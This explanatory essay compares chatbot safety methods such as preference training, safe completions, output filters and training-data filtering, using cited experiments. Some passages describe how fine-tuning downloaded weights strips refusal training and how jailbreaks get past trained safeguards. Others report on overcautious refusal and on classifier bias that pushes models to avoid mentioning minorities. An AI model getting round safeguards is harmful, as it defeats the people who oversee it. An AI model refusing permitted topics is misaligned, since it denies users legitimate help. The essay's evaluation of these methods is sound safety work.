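Most current chatbots learn from comparisons between replies. After some initial training on good examples, the generator writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A reward model, which gives each reply a score r, learns from many such choices by minimising this loss:

L = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator so that its replies score higher. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the generator on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

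A language model can also make the comparisons, guided by written principles. Anthropic did this in Constitutional AI, a method for training the generator. Its later Constitutional Classifiers resemble that method. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches the rules more directly. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) outline in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a model receives a prompt with the relevant policy, reasons about the policy in writing and answers. The generator then trains on the prompt, reasoning and answer, without the policy, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.

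#### Safe completions

Yuan and colleagues built on that method for GPT-5, because refusal training had taught earlier models to judge the request more than the answer. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

Safe-completion training works in two stages. In the first, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, two reward models score each reply between 0 and 1. One gives a safety score s, which falls further for worse violations, and the other gives a helpfulness score h. The reward is their product:

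r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview but no instructions. A step-by-step guide might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and multiplying the two gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, and an overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the guide would get 1.0 and the refusal 1.1, so a small scoring error could give the guide a higher reward than the refusal.

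Training the generator on judgements of its outputs is similar to filtering them, since both methods assess the text the user would receive. But in training, the assessment happens before the generator is used, and its effect has to persist in the generator afterwards.

### How much harm each method prevents

Xu and colleagues used the same classifiers to filter the chatbot's replies and to choose which training replies to replace. The table shows how each method did in the 180 hostile conversations described earlier.

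| Protection | Acceptable replies under attack | Subject changes in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Built in, trained from scratch | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Built in, by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Built in, with a classifier trained on extra machine-labelled text | 78.3% | 0.5% |
| Filter, with that second classifier | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary filter | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Filter retrained on attacks against chatbots | 94.4% | 0.3% |

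With the first classifier, filtering gave 21 more acceptable replies out of 180 than fine-tuning the generator to be safe. With the second classifier, it gave only 10 more, which could be chance. The 94.4% for filtering with the classifier retrained on attacks can't be fairly compared with the 78.3% for fine-tuning, because the team never used that classifier to fine-tune the generator.

A likely reason the filter did better is that the trained generator had to learn indirectly, from examples, what the classifier would flag. It then had to apply this to hostile conversations unlike most of its training data.

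Training the bot worked much better than word lists. On the same Reddit conversations, between 7.9% and 9.1% of replies were flagged with the lists, compared with 0.9% for the fine-tuned bot. The 0.9% figure may be too low, because the classifier that counted the bad replies had learned from much of the same data as the one that chose which replies to replace. The team didn't use that classifier to evaluate the filters for the same reason.

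Gains on ordinary prompts can also disappear under attack. Xu and colleagues trained another bot to write in a chosen style. Asking for a "calm" style cut the share of flagged replies from 16.1% to 3.8%, but when people tried to provoke the bot, 60.0% of its replies were acceptable with the calm style and 62.2% with no style set.

#### Filtering the data against filtering the output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues made the other direct comparison at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Their generator had 1.4 billion parameters and continued text instead of holding a conversation. To filter the training data, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on the Perspective API and trained new generators on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.

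For output filtering, they sampled up to four continuations from the original generator and kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, they kept the lowest-scoring one, so this filter always returned an answer. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Method | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
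|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filtering | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filtering | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Output filtering had the best results in every column. The test favoured filtering the training data, because Perspective both selected that data and scored the results, while the output filter used a different classifier. Human raters confirmed that all the methods reduced toxicity, though the automatic scores overestimated how much remained.

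#### What has changed since

These generators predate modern alignment, so neither had learned from human preferences or written policies, and neither could reason about a request before answering. The two studies show that a classifier beat the training methods of 2020 and 2021, but they can't show whether it beats safe completions.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 on openly malicious ones. Because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, the team ran a fairer test with two smaller models that differed only in whether they were trained with safe completions or refusals. The safe-completion model was safer on the unclear prompts and about equally safe on the others. It did slightly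 worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though these extra failures were probably less severe.

Unsafe answers tend to be less harmful when they come from a model trained to give safe completions. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This fits the training method, since a model that has learned to omit operational detail may omit some even when it should have refused.

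These results all compare training methods with each other, so they don't show how safe completions compare with an output filter. They do suggest that some unsafe outputs remain for a filter to catch. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, outside reviewers rated about 10% of GPT-5's answers unsafe. The reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, and the prompts were much harder than average traffic, so the rate in ordinary use will be far lower.

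### False alarms, and what a classifier passes on

Trained generators can do better than filters on harmless requests. In the Facebook experiment, the two bots fine-tuned for safety interrupted friendly chat less often than the ordinary filter did. The filter retrained on attacks did about as well, so the bots had little advantage over it.

Training the generator has a larger advantage over filtering today, because a generator can adjust its answer while most filters can only pass or block it. In one test, outside reviewers found the smaller safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The rest were ties. A filter that sends blocked requests to another model gets part of this benefit but loses the harmless part of the original answer.

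Most training methods still need a way to identify harmful content, often a classifier. Developers can use the classifier to select documents to delete, select replies to replace, or set the reward, and its mistakes then affect what the generator learns.

Suppose the safety reward model wrongly gives low scores to answers containing the word "Muslim", and the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A helpful, accurate answer about fasting might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.3 for safety, for a reward of 0.27. A vague answer that avoids mentioning Muslims might score 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.40. Reinforcement learning will then favour the vague answer. If an output filter made the same mistake, the user would see a block and could report it, and the developer could retrain the classifier. A generator trained on the faulty reward would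 instead give the user a worse answer, with no block to report.

The classifier's misses also carry over to a generator trained on its scores. If the classifier doesn't detect polite contempt, the generator gets full reward for producing it, so training won't discourage it. Using the same classifier again as the output filter won't help, since it will pass what it passed in training.

#### Text about minorities

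Welbl and colleagues measured this effect on their filtered generators using the loss on a text, which is higher when a generator is worse at predicting it. The original generator had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414). Data filtering raised both losses, but raised the loss for women more. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English, which the original generator already predicted less well, than on tweets in white-aligned English.

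Deleting toxic documents need not cause this by itself, but classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by and about these groups more often, so the filter also deleted harmless examples the generator could have learned from. Neither this study nor the June 2026 audit of data filters and guard models covered religion, but the same mechanism would apply to text about Islam or Judaism if the classifier treats those words as signs of toxicity.

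The output filter raised the loss by a small and similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13. It would be wrong to conclude that output filtering is fair. Suppose a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can then make a text at most 1 ÷ ε times less likely, so for a text of n tokens:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) ÷ n

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would have an ε of 0.01. On a text of 100 tokens, its loss would rise by at most 4.6 ÷ 100, or 0.046 per token. This measure would therefore barely change even if a filter made women almost disappear from the output. Testing an output filter for bias requires counting its false alarms for each group.

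Optimising against a classifier also makes its score less useful as a test. Human raters found that, after strong detoxification, most of the continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most heavily filtered generator's continuations that scored above 0.5. Further training to remove these continuations would mainly teach the generator to stop mentioning gay people.

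### Speed of update and cost

A developer can add a word or a hash to a list in minutes. Updating a classifier takes longer, though Sangfor needed 16 to 24 hours once its staff had confirmed a problem. Training the generator is the slowest. After more fine-tuning, developers must check that nothing else has got worse, and changing how the generator's original training data is filtered means retraining it from scratch. Data filtering therefore suits dangers that change slowly, such as the biology of known pathogens, rather than newly coined insults.

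Training the generator takes computing beforehand but adds none to each reply, while a filter adds some every time. Facebook's two-part system had to keep both the chatbot and the classifier in memory, and DeepMind's output filter could require up to four drafts. The gap has since narrowed, and Anthropic's latest classifiers for weapons information add about 1% to the generator's computing.

Training data needs to be filtered only once. O'Brien and colleagues ran their word list and classifier on 80 high-end processors for about a day and a half, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the generator. The larger drawback can be lost quality. With Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter generator predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1%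 to 34.9%.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no such loss in subjects unrelated to their filter. They removed less than a tenth of the documents, all on a narrow range of subjects, while the strictest DeepMind filter removed 78%. Dangerous biology takes up a small and fairly distinct part of the training data, whereas rudeness appears throughout it and is hard to remove without losing a lot of useful text.

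### Finding out what the safeguard does

Anyone with a copy of a word list can read it. A classifier is harder to understand, but a developer can test it separately, record every score and run a new version on live traffic without enforcing its decisions. Training the generator leaves no separate part to inspect. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that if a foundation model refuses political criticism, it may suppress that speech in every product built on it. The report adds that people can't easily detect such bias. Some refusals cite a law or policy, while others give no reason.

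In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

It is hard to tell a generator's refusal from a filter's block, which also distorts comparisons between models. *RefusalBench* put identical biology prompts to 19 leading models in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider was the strongest predictor of refusal. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API, where 99.8% of the firm refusals carried the same safety-policy code. According to the study, the effect probably comes from the route to the model and not from the model's weights. A reader who saw only the refusal rates would have attributed to training refusals that came mostly from a filter.

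Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five tests. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. If it rewarded only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. The article treats refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider's interface.

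The index tests closed models through their makers' own services, including any filters, but runs models with open weights locally, without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to simulate what a determined person could do with each. But a closed model's lead over an open one may come from its filter, its training or both, so the overall ranking doesn't compare filtering with training.

The index can't settle the question for religious hatred either, because its first version covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, ideological preference and other matters of judgement.

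### When the weights are released

Training the generator has its clearest advantage when people can download the model. They can then run it without the filter, as Xu and colleagues noted in 2020. They can also run it without word lists or any other check outside the generator.

Ordinary refusal training still works after a model is downloaded, but people can undo it by fine-tuning the model further. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. They therefore tested whether a generator that had never learned about biological threats would be harder to tamper with. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the relevant documents, and then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about those threats.

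The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as the best earlier methods. They also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing method that scrambles the generator's internal activations when it processes dangerous material.

Running 10,000 training steps isn't very expensive for someone who already has the equipment. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, since a comparable set of research data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material, and their models were weak by current standards.

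Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the method works better as models grow. They removed medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

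Despite its lack of medical knowledge, the token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was much worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily allow questions about neurology while blocking those about infectious disease.

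#### Why abuse is different

Removing toxic text from training data has not given the same protection. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts from a few documents, while abuse is a tendency that needs no special knowledge. For example, a model that has never read abuse of Hindus still has the ordinary vocabulary needed to write it.

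Some toxic training text may even help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then detoxified the models with several methods, including direct preference optimisation and steering, which shifts the generator's activations away from toxicity during generation. Toxicity scores run from 0 (least toxic) to 100.

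| Training data | Untreated | Preference optimisation | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.40 | 38.86 | 36.30 | 19.82 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 27.45 | 16.25 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but ended up much less toxic. Li and colleagues think it had formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training could suppress. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan data exceeded 10% of the training data. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text.

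The scores come from Perspective, which misses a lot of hatred without slurs, so a score of 2.63 doesn't mean the model had become harmless. Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave the steering off, which returns the score to 49.50. The experiment is a reason not to delete every hateful document if the developer keeps control of the model, but the choice is less clear if the developer plans to release it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) takes another approach, which is to clean up hateful text and train on the result, and includes religion among its categories.

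### Using the methods together

A developer can combine these methods. In the DeepMind comparison, output filtering alone left a 31% chance of at least one toxic continuation after a toxic prompt, and adding data filtering reduced it to 8%. OpenAI kept its filters when it introduced the new training, and its *From hard refusals to safe-completions* shows content filtering as one of a series of safeguard layers for GPT-5.

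Methods combine best when they fail in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biological knowledge could still answer questions well when given scientific abstracts that contained the answers. Circuit breaking prevented this, and filtering the training data made up for circuit breaking's weakness against fine-tuning. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

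For a model that stays on the company's servers, this weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the generator consult a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get proper answers, while an anonymous user who jailbroke the generator could extract much less.

Fixed rules can serve as the low-compute first stage of a cascade, as in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, where a word list flags suspicious text for a classifier to check. The classifier is meant to catch harmful outputs that the generator still produces, and to be updated quickly when people find a new way around the generator's training. A fixed pattern can block exact copies of a new jailbreak while the classifier is being retrained.

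Adding a layer also changes how well the others work. In the earlier example, 1,700 of every million outputs were hateful, and 61% of the flags from a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate were correct. If better training cuts the hateful outputs to 170 per million, the filter catches 153 of them but still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 13% of its flags are correct. Its recall will probably fall too, because training removes the crude cases first and leaves the subtle ones. A developer who improves the generator therefore needs to reset the filter's threshold and collect new examples from the improved generator's mistakes.
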